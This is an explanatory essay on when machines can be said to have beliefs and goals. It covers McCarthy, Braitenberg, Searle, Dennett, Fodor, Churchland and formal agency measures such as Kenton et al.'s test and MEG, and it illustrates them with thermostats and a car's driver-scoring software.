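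McCarthy holds that a good list of a machine's beliefs is as consistent as possible and includes their obvious consequences. New beliefs should come from observation, messages or earlier beliefs. The list should make the machine's behaviour rational, meaning that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless it has a goal that involves lying. A short list is better than a long one that explains no more.

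Here are three invented lists for the thermostat, assuming in each case that its goal is for the room to be OK.

| Temperature | Thermostat's action | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below the setting | Turns heating on | "Too cold" | "Too hot" | "Too cold" and "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" |
| Near the setting | Changes nothing | "OK" | "OK" | "OK" and "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" |
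| A degree or more above the setting | Turns heating off | "Too hot" | "Too cold" | "Too hot" and "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" |

List B makes the thermostat irrational, because it would be heating a room that it believed was already too hot. List C is longer than list A but explains nothing more, so list A is the best of the three. The preference for short lists also means that a stone gets no beliefs, since it does nothing that beliefs would help explain.

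McCarthy compares this with solving a cryptogram. A solver who finds a cipher that yields a sensible message can't prove that it is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short. A thermostat is like a very short cryptogram, because more than one list of beliefs can fit it. McCarthy mentions another possible list, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it isn't clear which list is better. His rule is that a machine believes something if all the reasonably good lists include it. By this rule, the thermostat probably believes that the room is too cold, because that follows from the two temperatures, but it doesn't believe that the room is at 17 degrees, because list A leaves that out.

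### What a driver-scoring car could believe

In a note to the 1979 paper, McCarthy says it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats. He thinks the same may be true of a computer's hardware without its program. A car that scores its driver differs from the cars he knew because it is part of a system that runs software. The software, whether it runs in the car or elsewhere, is a better candidate for having beliefs than the car itself.

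In the 1983 article, he suggests that a cash machine that also handled loans might believe "This person is a good credit risk". Tesla's software could have a similar belief about a driver. The table applies his criteria to that software and to the kind of distraction camera the EU requires.

| Possible belief | Could it have this belief? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The car is slowing at more than 0.3 g" | Yes | It comes from a sensor and affects the score |
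| "The light ahead is yellow" (version 2.2) | Yes | It comes from a camera and stops hard braking from counting |
| "Drivers like this one have about 0.7 collisions per million miles" | Yes | It follows from the other figures and determines the score |
| "The driver has looked down for too long" (distraction camera) | Yes | It comes from observation and triggers a warning |
| "This driver follows too closely 22% of the time" (oldest hardware) | No | The figure is the same for everyone, whatever they do |
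| "She is bad at driving" | No | It explains nothing that a belief about her risk doesn't |
| "I may have missed a yellow light" | No | The formula has no place for doubts about its own inputs |
| "I don't like her" | No | For McCarthy, liking someone requires a concept of her welfare |

Saying that the car has a belief about the yellow light is useful as well as legitimate. A driver who loses points for stopping at one can say that the car didn't know the light was yellow, and then check whether something is blocking the camera.

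"My car thinks I'm a bad driver" is harder to justify. Hard braking and driving late at night both raise the predicted number of collisions, and the software doesn't otherwise distinguish a fault in her driving from a risky time of day. A belief that she is likely to crash is therefore enough to explain her score, without an opinion about her skill.

McCarthy also denies that a thermostat has beliefs about its own beliefs. It may believe that the room is too hot, but it doesn't believe that it believes this. Tesla's scoring software seems to lack such beliefs too. It probably comes closest when it assumes a score of 90 for new customers. McCarthy counts it as a simple form of introspection when a program checks whether it has some information and, if not, asks for it. Tesla's software presumably checks whether a customer has a score yet, but if there is none, it uses the default instead of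 asking.

The car also has few goals. A thermostat that believes the room is too cold turns on the heating, but Tesla doesn't describe the car as driving differently after a low score. The insurance business charges more for a low score, so any goal belongs to a system larger than the car. The distraction camera is much more like the thermostat, since it detects a lapse in attention and triggers a warning that may end it.

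McCarthy does allow for beliefs that have no effect. If the wires between a thermostat and its furnace were cut, McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this may help someone repair the system. But that thermostat is part of a broken heating system, whereas in California the score doesn't affect the premium even when everything is working.

### Two sensors and two motors

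McCarthy's lists refer to a machine's internal states. Someone who can see only its behaviour can easily ascribe too much to it, as the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed in his book *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984). The book describes a series of imaginary machines. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, considers them a milestone in the study of intelligent behaviour. Some of the simplest are carts with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. In Vehicles 2a and 2b, more light on a sensor makes the motor connected to it run faster. The only difference is that 2b's wires cross.

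| Vehicle | Wiring | What happens when a lamp is ahead on the left | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Left sensor to left motor, right sensor to right motor | The left wheel turns faster, so the cart swings right, away from the lamp | Fear |
| 2b | Left sensor to right motor, right sensor to left motor | The right wheel turns faster, so the cart swings left and hits the lamp at speed | Aggression |

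Vehicle 2a also slows down once it reaches a darker place, as if it felt safe there. But if the lamp is directly ahead, both wheels speed up equally and it may drive straight into the lamp. Someone who believed 2a was afraid of light would have predicted that it would avoid the lamp.

Braitenberg called his general lesson the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to simulating the machines, explains that it is much harder to guess a machine's internal structure from its behaviour than to create a structure that produces the behaviour. A builder can connect the wires and watch what the cart does, while an observer sees only the cart's path, which many different designs could produce.

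For example, a cart that turns towards a lamp may be Vehicle 2b or Vehicle 3a. Vehicle 3a has uncrossed wires, like 2a, but light slows its motors. A lamp on the left slows the left wheel, so the cart turns left, just as 2b does. To tell them apart, the observer has to notice that 2b speeds up as it approaches, while 3a slows down and comes to rest facing the lamp. Braitenberg called this behaviour love. Even then, she can't rule out a cart with an onboard computer that follows a map. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024), which reports on a recent book about the vehicles, also describes how seemingly intelligent behaviour can come from the interaction between a simple machine and its environment.

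Cosma Shalizi, in a review of Braitenberg's book, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same law. If lifelike behavior is so easy to design, perhaps nature's methods aren't hopelessly complicated either.

The vehicles are a problem for anyone who defines fear or belief by behaviour alone. They are less of a problem for McCarthy, who had pointed out that programmers can produce the same behaviour in many ways. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, says that people should ascribe no more mental qualities to a machine than its structure and behaviour warrant. Vehicle 2b might get the beliefs "It is brighter on the left" and "It is brighter on the right", and the goal of reaching the light. Adding a desire to destroy the lamp would explain nothing more. Even so, McCarthy's theory seems to imply that a cart with two wires has beliefs and a goal.

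### Does this leave anything special about minds?

The philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's claim about thermostats his "all-time favourite" among exaggerated claims for computers, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* reproduces. He had once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the three.

Searle argued against the claim in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He says the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. We should therefore reject any theory that implies both have them, because it fails to explain what it was meant to explain. We can add the float valve in a toilet cistern to his examples. It lets water in until the tank is full, so by McCarthy's criteria it could believe that the tank is full or that it isn't, and have the goal of filling it.

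McCarthy's 1983 drafts contain a possible reply, although he doesn't present it as an answer to this objection. He says that machines have mental qualities "to differing extents", and compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. People wouldn't bother with numbers if they only ever had one of anything, but mathematicians understand the number system best when it includes zero and one. McCarthy thinks leaving out the easy cases of belief would be like starting to count at two.

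This answers part of the objection, because McCarthy can still point to much that people have and thermostats lack. People draw conclusions from their beliefs and have beliefs about those beliefs. They can believe general truths as well as facts about the room they are in. A psychologist who accepted his theory would still have nearly as much to explain as before.

But these differences concern how many beliefs a thing has and what kinds they are, and they don't make the thermostat's "The room is too cold" any less of a belief. One is as much a number as a million is, so the comparison with numbers suggests that the thermostat's belief is as genuine as its owner's. Searle would disagree. He would say the thermostat has zero beliefs, like the stone, and the comparison gives him no reason to change that count.

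Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat conflicts with McCarthy's own definition of legitimacy, which requires the ascription to express the same information about the machine as about a person. If a woman hears that her husband believes the room is too cold, she can expect him to put on a jumper, close a window or ask who turned the heating down. She can also expect him to change his mind if he finds out that he has a fever. If she hears the same about the thermostat, she can expect it to turn on the heating. McCarthy even accepts that the thermostat needn't understand the concept "too cold". The two ascriptions have something in common, but they clearly don't express the same information.

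His remarks about the dog suggest a weaker requirement, since he says only that the statement about the dog "corresponds in an informative way" with similar statements about people. The thermostat can meet that requirement, and so can the scoring software when it predicts 0.7 collisions per million miles. Searle could accept this and still deny that either has a belief, because he thinks a belief must mean something to the system that has it, not just to the people who describe it. Dennett, who also used the thermostat as an example, thought there was no deeper fact of that kind.

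## When is it right to explain a thing by its beliefs and goals?

Dennett treats explaining a machine by its beliefs and goals as a method of prediction, which is right to use when it predicts the machine's behaviour well. He later added the bolder claim that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

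Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways for a chess player to work out what a computer opponent will do next.

Taking the physical stance, she predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the electricity through the machine until it printed a move, but there are far too many parts to track. People mostly take this stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

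From the design stance, she ignores the materials and assumes that the machine will work as designed. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. Most people treat an alarm clock this way, knowing when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the design stance won't help anyone predict what the clock does when pumped full of liquid helium, as Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers*.

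A chess player who takes the intentional stance towards a computer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict by following the instructions. An opponent could still use the rules, the position and the goal of checkmate to work out the best move, and expect the computer to make it. This is riskier than the design stance, which assumes only that the program works as designed, because it also assumes that the program plays well. It seldom singles out one move, but it may narrow dozens of legal moves down to about six worth considering.

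*True Believers* sets out the method in more detail. The observer assumes the system has the beliefs it ought to have, roughly all the truths that matter to its interests and that it has been in a position to learn. She also assumes it has the desires it ought to have, such as food and survival for an animal. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. If a mouse can see a cat waiting on one side and cheese on the other, anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mice. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

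In 1971, Dennett thought it didn't matter whether people said the computer had "beliefs" or "information", since their predictions would be the same. He claimed only that treating the computer as a believer was useful, and that a person could switch stances depending on whether she was competing against it, redesigning it or repairing it. By 1981, he was saying that any system we can predict well by ascribing beliefs to it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

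### The three stances and the driver's score

An owner can take all three stances towards a car that scores her driving. In the table, we assume that when she takes the intentional stance, she treats the car as wanting to give low scores to drivers likely to crash.

| Situation | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented driver, who often brakes hard | 78, after tracing every circuit involved | 78, from the formula | Well below 100 |
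| A spotless driver with a late-night figure of 10% | 93.5, after the same work | 93.5, from the formula | Somewhat below 100, if the car believes night driving is risky |
| Hard braking for a yellow light that the camera can't see (version 2.2) | Dirt on the lens keeps out the light | The braking counts | The car doesn't know the light is yellow, so the braking counts |
| Water in the electronics | A short circuit, and perhaps no score | No prediction, because the car isn't working as designed | No prediction, for the same reason |

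The intentional stance predicts reasonably well here, but it never predicts anything the formula doesn't. To get from "well below 100" to 78, the owner would have to say that the car believes hard braking has a weight of 1.2590, and so on for the other factors. She could learn these weights only from the formula, so attributing the belief to the car would only restate what she already knew about its design. The chess player of 1971, by contrast, had no usable formula.

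An explanation in terms of beliefs also leaves out how the behavior comes about, even when it predicts well. Dennett predicts that if he asks a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. This doesn't explain how anyone multiplies. It takes for granted that mathematicians are intelligent, which is what psychology has to explain. Dennett compares assuming intelligence to taking out a loan, which a theorist repays by describing parts that do the work without being intelligent themselves. For the car, the published formula already describes how the score is produced.

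### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

If successful prediction is enough for belief, then everything seems to have beliefs. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does.

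He replies that the audience gains no predictive power from this story. They already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and they chose its belief and desire to match that. But treating people, animals and chess computers as believers is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

An owner who attributes beliefs about exact weights to her car is doing the same thing as someone who attributes beliefs to the lectern. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a related test, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sights and smells. In all these episodes the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get some, and a chemical account of each episode is unlikely to reveal anything else that unites them. A thermostat has a single mechanism that covers every case,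 so attributing beliefs to it doesn't unify anything. The same is true of the car, because its formula covers all its scores.

Dennett's reply to the lectern objection leads to another objection, that people need the intentional stance only because they aren't clever enough to do without it. Engineers understand thermostats without it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do by tracking particles. People would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. Does it follow that people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view?

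Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something real. They could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. The Martians wouldn't see what these ways have in common unless they saw that each is an order for 500 shares.

He also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the path of every vehicle on the way, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

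The argument is strong for people, because nobody has another description that captures what all the ways of ordering shares have in common. It is weaker for the car, because the formula captures what the cases have in common without mentioning beliefs. Drivers can brake too hard in countless ways, and the software could run on many kinds of chip, so a Martian who saw only particles would miss the common pattern here too.

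### How a thermostat could come to have beliefs about heat

Dennett grants McCarthy's thermostat a handful of beliefs, but not the belief that the room is too cold, since it has no concept of heat. At most, it believes that some thing, A, is too F or too G, and that doing K will make A more F. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, with no change inside it, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature in particular.

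He then imagines improving it with an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also gets more tasks, such as choosing the boiler's fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

With each addition to the device, fewer interpretations fit. A device that watches for shivering people and shops for fuel would be of little use for controlling a train. Eventually, heating this room is the only job anyone can imagine it doing well, and Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the room. He notes that McCarthy makes the same point with his comparison to a cryptogram.

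Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which the improved thermostat starts to represent the world. It gradually becomes more closely tied to its surroundings, and people differ from it only in being tied much more closely to theirs. Even they could be fooled if someone moved them to a planet they couldn't tell from Earth. As with the thermostat, their beliefs are about the boiler in their own cellar because that is the one they are connected to.

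By this measure, the scoring software is much like the simple thermostat. It takes in a few figures and produces a score, and would work just as well on figures from a driving game. The part of the system that recognises yellow lights is harder to use for anything else, since it needs a camera and something that looks like a traffic light.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses data compression to explain what sort of fact it is that the intentional stance works. Data compression means describing something in fewer symbols than it takes to list all its parts. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, gives the example of a string of twenty digits in which 0 and 1 alternate. It can be shortened to "Write '01' ten times", whereas a random string has to be copied out in full. Dennett says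 that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

He illustrates this with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black squares, and changed some of the dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send the rule for the squares and a list of the exceptions. If a proportion p of the dots are exceptions, the shortest possible list averages about 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits.

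| Dots changed | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits saved, before adding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 1% noise, the squares are obvious and the rule saves many bits. At 50%, the rule saves none and takes a few bits to state, so the picture has no pattern of squares, even though the same program produced it. At levels in between, the squares are a real pattern with some noise.

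Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him. Predicting this by tracing the light to his eyes and the signals through his nerves would be hopeless.

His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess computer on the grid out of about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. Although every cell is visible and the rule accounts for them all, the description in terms of chess is vastly shorter, and it is usually right if the program plays well.

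Beliefs are real in roughly the way a centre of gravity is. Nobody could find an object's centre of gravity by cutting the object open, but people can be right or wrong about where it is, and knowing where it is helps them predict when the object will tip over. Dennett contrasts the centre of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it.

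Part of this account depends on the observer. Gładziejewski explains that how far a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact, but people's aims and abilities determine how much lost detail and how much calculation they will accept. Dennett accepts that two observers might interpret the same woman differently and both predict her well over the years. They might disagree even about her most important decisions, and each might treat their own failed predictions as noise. He thinks there may then be no further fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this theory is committed to beliefs being real, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a system as having the pattern.

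### Sentences in the head, or no beliefs at all

Folk psychology predicts people's behaviour very well, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the best explanation was that beliefs are actual states inside people that cause what they do. Frances Egan describes his theory in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Believing that Clinton is a Democrat means having an inner sentence with that meaning, in a "language of thought", and standing in the right computational relation to it. Wanting him to be a Democrat would involve the same sentence in a different relation. If scientists found such sentences, they would show that folk psychology was right about what goes on inside people.

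In 1981, Dennett expected some version of this theory to prove correct. The brain is finite, yet people can learn almost any number of new words, skills and ideas, and language was the only known system flexible enough to serve as a model. But he thought Fodor's supporters were confusing two claims. The first, which he considered beyond doubt, is that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces it, which is a guess that could be wrong. He later pointed out that birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

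By 1991, he favoured another explanation of why beliefs seem like separate sentences. People express their states of mind in words, and because words are separate items, the states seem more clear-cut than they are. The philosopher Paul Churchland held the same idea but drew a much more radical conclusion.

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that folk psychology is a "radically false theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Wilfrid Sellars had suggested in 1956 that people inherit a theory of minds from their culture rather than learning what minds are like by looking inward. Sellars thought the theory was true, but if it is a theory, it could be false. Churchland complained that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, and has hardly improved since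 the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace it, including the concept of belief. He didn't deny that it predicts behaviour well, which a false theory can also do.

For Fodor, whether the driver's remark "my car thinks I'm a bad driver" is true depends on what is inside the system. The stored figure for her predicted collisions would have to mean something about her and function as a belief does. For Churchland, the remark is false, as is "my husband thinks I'm a bad driver".

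### Beliefs without rationality

Dennett's method is to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing and assume that it acts rationally on them. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that people can do either without the other. In his example, an observer might say that a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in the kitchen. To predict what it will do, she still needs to link these states to its behaviour.

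Dennett connects a robot's beliefs and desires to its behaviour by assuming that it will do whatever is most rational. An observer could instead rely on a mechanical rule that whenever the robot wants to recharge and believes the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. If the robot wants to recharge and believes the station is in the kitchen, both methods lead her to expect it there. The predictions differ if the rule is a strange one, such as that the robot turns round once and stops. She can still predict this from its beliefs and desires, without assuming that the behaviour is rational. Datteri suggests calling this approach a "mentalistic design stance".

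Many drivers may ascribe beliefs to the distraction camera in a car while expecting it to follow a rule. A driver might say that it beeps whenever it thinks she has looked down for too long, but she expects it to do so even if beeping makes things worse.

One can also assume that a system is rational without ascribing mental states to it. Datteri points to "rational analysis", a method from psychology that predicts behaviour by working out the best response to the environment, while leaving open how the system arrives at it. Someone could apply it to Tesla's formula by assuming that the weights predict collisions about as well as the available measurements allow. She would then expect a penalty for driving late at night, without assuming that the software believes anything.

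Dennett argued in 1971 that an observer can't use beliefs to predict what a system will do without also assuming that it draws sensible conclusions from them. Datteri's rules show that something else can take the place of this assumption. Dennett could answer that an observer who relies on such rules has returned to the design stance and kept only the word "belief". He said himself that observers return to that stance as they discover more irrationality in a system. Datteri's distinction still matters for research on what people expect of robots. He finds that studies of whether people take the intentional stance usually ask if they ascribe mental states to a robot, not if they expect it to act rationally. Knowing that a person thinks a self-driving car wants to avoid her doesn't tell us whether she would step out in front of it.

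### Can ignorance make a belief real?

Suppose two people own the same model of car and have identical scores. The first owner has read the scoring formula. The second hasn't, and relies instead on the idea that the car dislikes rough driving. The idea lets her make predictions she otherwise couldn't, so her car seems to pass the test that the lectern failed. The first owner gains nothing from the idea, so her car fails, even though the cars are identical.

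Dennett wanted to avoid this result. He says that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. The stance would work equally well for both cars, but it would also work perfectly on the lectern. Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern depends on his audience, who already knew what the lectern would do.

Compression suggests a test that doesn't depend on the audience. "It stays put" is shorter than the story about the centre of the civilised world and predicts just as much, so the lectern's supposed beliefs are superfluous. But *Real Patterns* requires only that a description be shorter than the full list of data, even if another description is better. The idea that a car dislikes rough driving probably meets this requirement, since it would help someone guess a year of scores a little better than chance. It would then describe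 a real pattern, though a much noisier one than the formula describes.

Dennett could say that a thing has beliefs only if no better description of it exists. The car would then lose its beliefs, because the formula is more accurate and still easy to use. People would keep theirs only if no better description of them were possible, and it wouldn't be enough that nobody had found one yet. Churchland expected neuroscience to provide one. Dennett thought such a description would be too cumbersome to replace talk of beliefs.

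## Can we measure whether a system is an agent or only a device?

Dennett described his stances informally and left observers to decide which one works better. Several groups of researchers have since tried to make that decision by calculation. They focus mostly on goals, and by "agent" they mean, roughly, a system that pursues a goal.

### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system that takes inputs and produces outputs. A device is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. Each description gives some probability to the outputs that an observer has recorded. If she starts out thinking that "device" and "agent" are equally likely,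 Bayes' rule gives:

P(device | behaviour) = M_d / (M_d + M_g)

M_d is the probability of the recorded outputs if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules the observer allows. M_g is the probability of the same outputs if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals she allows. Both averages can give more weight to simple descriptions. In one version, a rule that takes n bits to write down gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so long, contrived rules get almost no weight.

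In an invented example, a car has given one distraction alert on each of ten drives, and the observer considers one rule and one goal. The rule is to alert the driver once she has looked down for 3.5 seconds. The goal is to keep her attention on the road, which would mean alerting her whenever that helps most. Each observed alert has a probability of 0.9 under the rule and 0.8 under the goal.

| | Rule (device) | Goal (agent) |
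|---|---|---|
| Probability of each alert | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability of all ten | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487 | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1074 |
| Probability of the description, given the alerts | 0.3487 / 0.4561 ≈ 0.76 | 0.1074 / 0.4561 ≈ 0.24 |

The probability of "device" would have been only 0.53 after one drive and 0.91 after twenty. It also depends on the observer's initial belief. An observer who began by thinking an agent three times as likely as a device would be almost undecided after ten drives, with the probability of "device" at 0.52.

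The figure of 0.76 only compares the rule with the goal, so the rule could still be a poor description. If the rule had given each alert a probability of 0.09 and the goal had given it 0.08, the figure would be the same, although both would be predicting badly. Something like this happened when Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules chose the next move from the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

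| What the triangle did | Device (−ln probability) | Agent (−ln probability) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

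Neither description fits the random moves well, but the method has to divide the probability between them. In another run, the triangle changed course from one balloon to another. An agent description with a single fixed goal did worse than the device description (92.14 against 64.49, where lower is better), but one that allowed the agent to switch goals did far better than either (30.30).

A system built as a device can still count as an agent on this approach. Orseau and colleagues' example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as a rule would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. They put the thermostat "on the knife edge", because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. Tesla's scoring software presumably counts as a device,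 since its whole rule fits on a page.

### What if the score had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau's method could mistake a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, the description "trying to stop the water" fits everything the rock does. The method also has little evidence to use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, since no description of the choice can be much shorter than the choice itself.

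Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit, for example, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

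To make this exact, they distinguish each variable from its mechanism, the rule that determines its value. If D is what a system does, D̃ is the rule by which it decides. An experimenter changes the mechanism of some other variable, W, while holding the remaining mechanisms fixed, and checks whether the system's rule changes:

P(D̃ | do(W̃ = w)) ≠ P(D̃ | do(W̃ = w′))

The word "do" means that the experimenter sets the value herself instead of waiting for it to occur. D counts as a decision, and W as the system's goal, if two further conditions hold. First, the system's rule must still respond when W has no further effects, which shows that W matters for its own sake. Second, the rule must stop responding when D has no effects, which shows that the system was adapting in order to influence something.

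In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can head left or right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. These figures swap if the experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 instead, or if she changes only the ice, making it so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that learns of either change and starts heading left is an agent by this definition.

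We can apply the same test to a car that scores its driver. Suppose that publishing scores made people drive worse, perhaps because low scores made them angry and high scores made them careless. A car that used a fixed formula would not change how it scored them. Many drivers' scores would fall because they were braking harder, but the same driving would still get the same score. The software therefore isn't an agent that aims at safer driving. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on a thermostat, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room.

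The answer changes if we include the people who made the system. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Tesla has revised its formula before, and would presumably do so again if scores caused crashes. The car and the company together may then pass the test, though the company does nearly all of the adapting.

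A system that updates itself is harder to classify. Suppose scoring software recalculates its weights every night from new collision data. If hard braking stopped predicting collisions, the software would soon stop penalising it. It would do this even if nobody saw the scores, so influencing drivers isn't its goal. But a researcher could add another variable to her model, the match between the scores and later collisions. The software does update its weights to improve that match, so it would now count as an agent whose goal is accuracy. Kenton and colleagues similarly treat one part of a learning program, the "critic", as an agent whose goal is for its estimates of reward to come true. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes.

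### How well a goal predicts a choice

Kenton's test gives a yes or a no. Two members of that team, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later helped to develop a measure that comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

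MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( ln π*(D | observations) − ln 1/n ) ]

The system's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The goal, U, assigns a value to each outcome. Each π* is an imaginary policy that achieves the goal to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible, so the set ranges from very poor to perfect pursuit of the goal. n is the number of available actions. E is the average over what the system actually does, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

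Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best of the imaginary policies also does so 80% of the time, so its predictions score 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 on average. Random guessing scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, because reliable failure scores as highly as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

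MEG and Kenton's test can disagree about the same machine. Suppose a simplified distraction camera always beeps when the driver looks at her lap and never when she looks at the road, and both situations are equally common. A beep brings her eyes back from her lap, but if she is already watching the road, it draws them to the dashboard. The camera therefore always makes the choice that leaves her looking at the road, and its MEG for that goal is 0.69, the maximum. But it fails Kenton's test because it follows a fixed rule. If beeping and silence swapped their effects, it would behave as before, and the driver would always end up looking away from the road. Its MEG would still be 0.69.

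The measure does rule out some empty claims. A system's MEG is zero for any goal it can't affect, so if nobody ever saw the scores, the scoring software's MEG for safer driving would be zero. MEG also tends to be lower for goals that are easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested the best possible policies for reaching a target area on a small grid. MEG was 37.8 when the target was one square and 16.8 when it was three, since many more policies would have done well by luck with the larger target.

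### A goal for every machine

Any fixed rule can look perfectly goal-directed if we choose the goal to match it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo state this as a theorem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), and a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

Their framework covers systems that may behave partly at random, which mathematicians call stochastic processes. An observer describes the system's beliefs and goals by inventing an environment, e, for it. The environment takes in the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. It also produces a success signal, which the system can't see. The observer may ascribe e to a system with policy π if no other policy has a better chance of success:

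π ∈ argmax over π′ of P(success at least once | π′, e)

The environment e represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants, and it needn't resemble the system's real surroundings. The observer can also update e as the system acts, but the beliefs it then ascribes to the system depend on the system's goal as well as its evidence. Suppose a system needs only one success and can't tell whether it has just had one. It probably has, in which case action A would bring a second. There is a small chance that it failed, in which case only action B can bring a first. The best policy is to choose B, as if the system were certain that it had failed.

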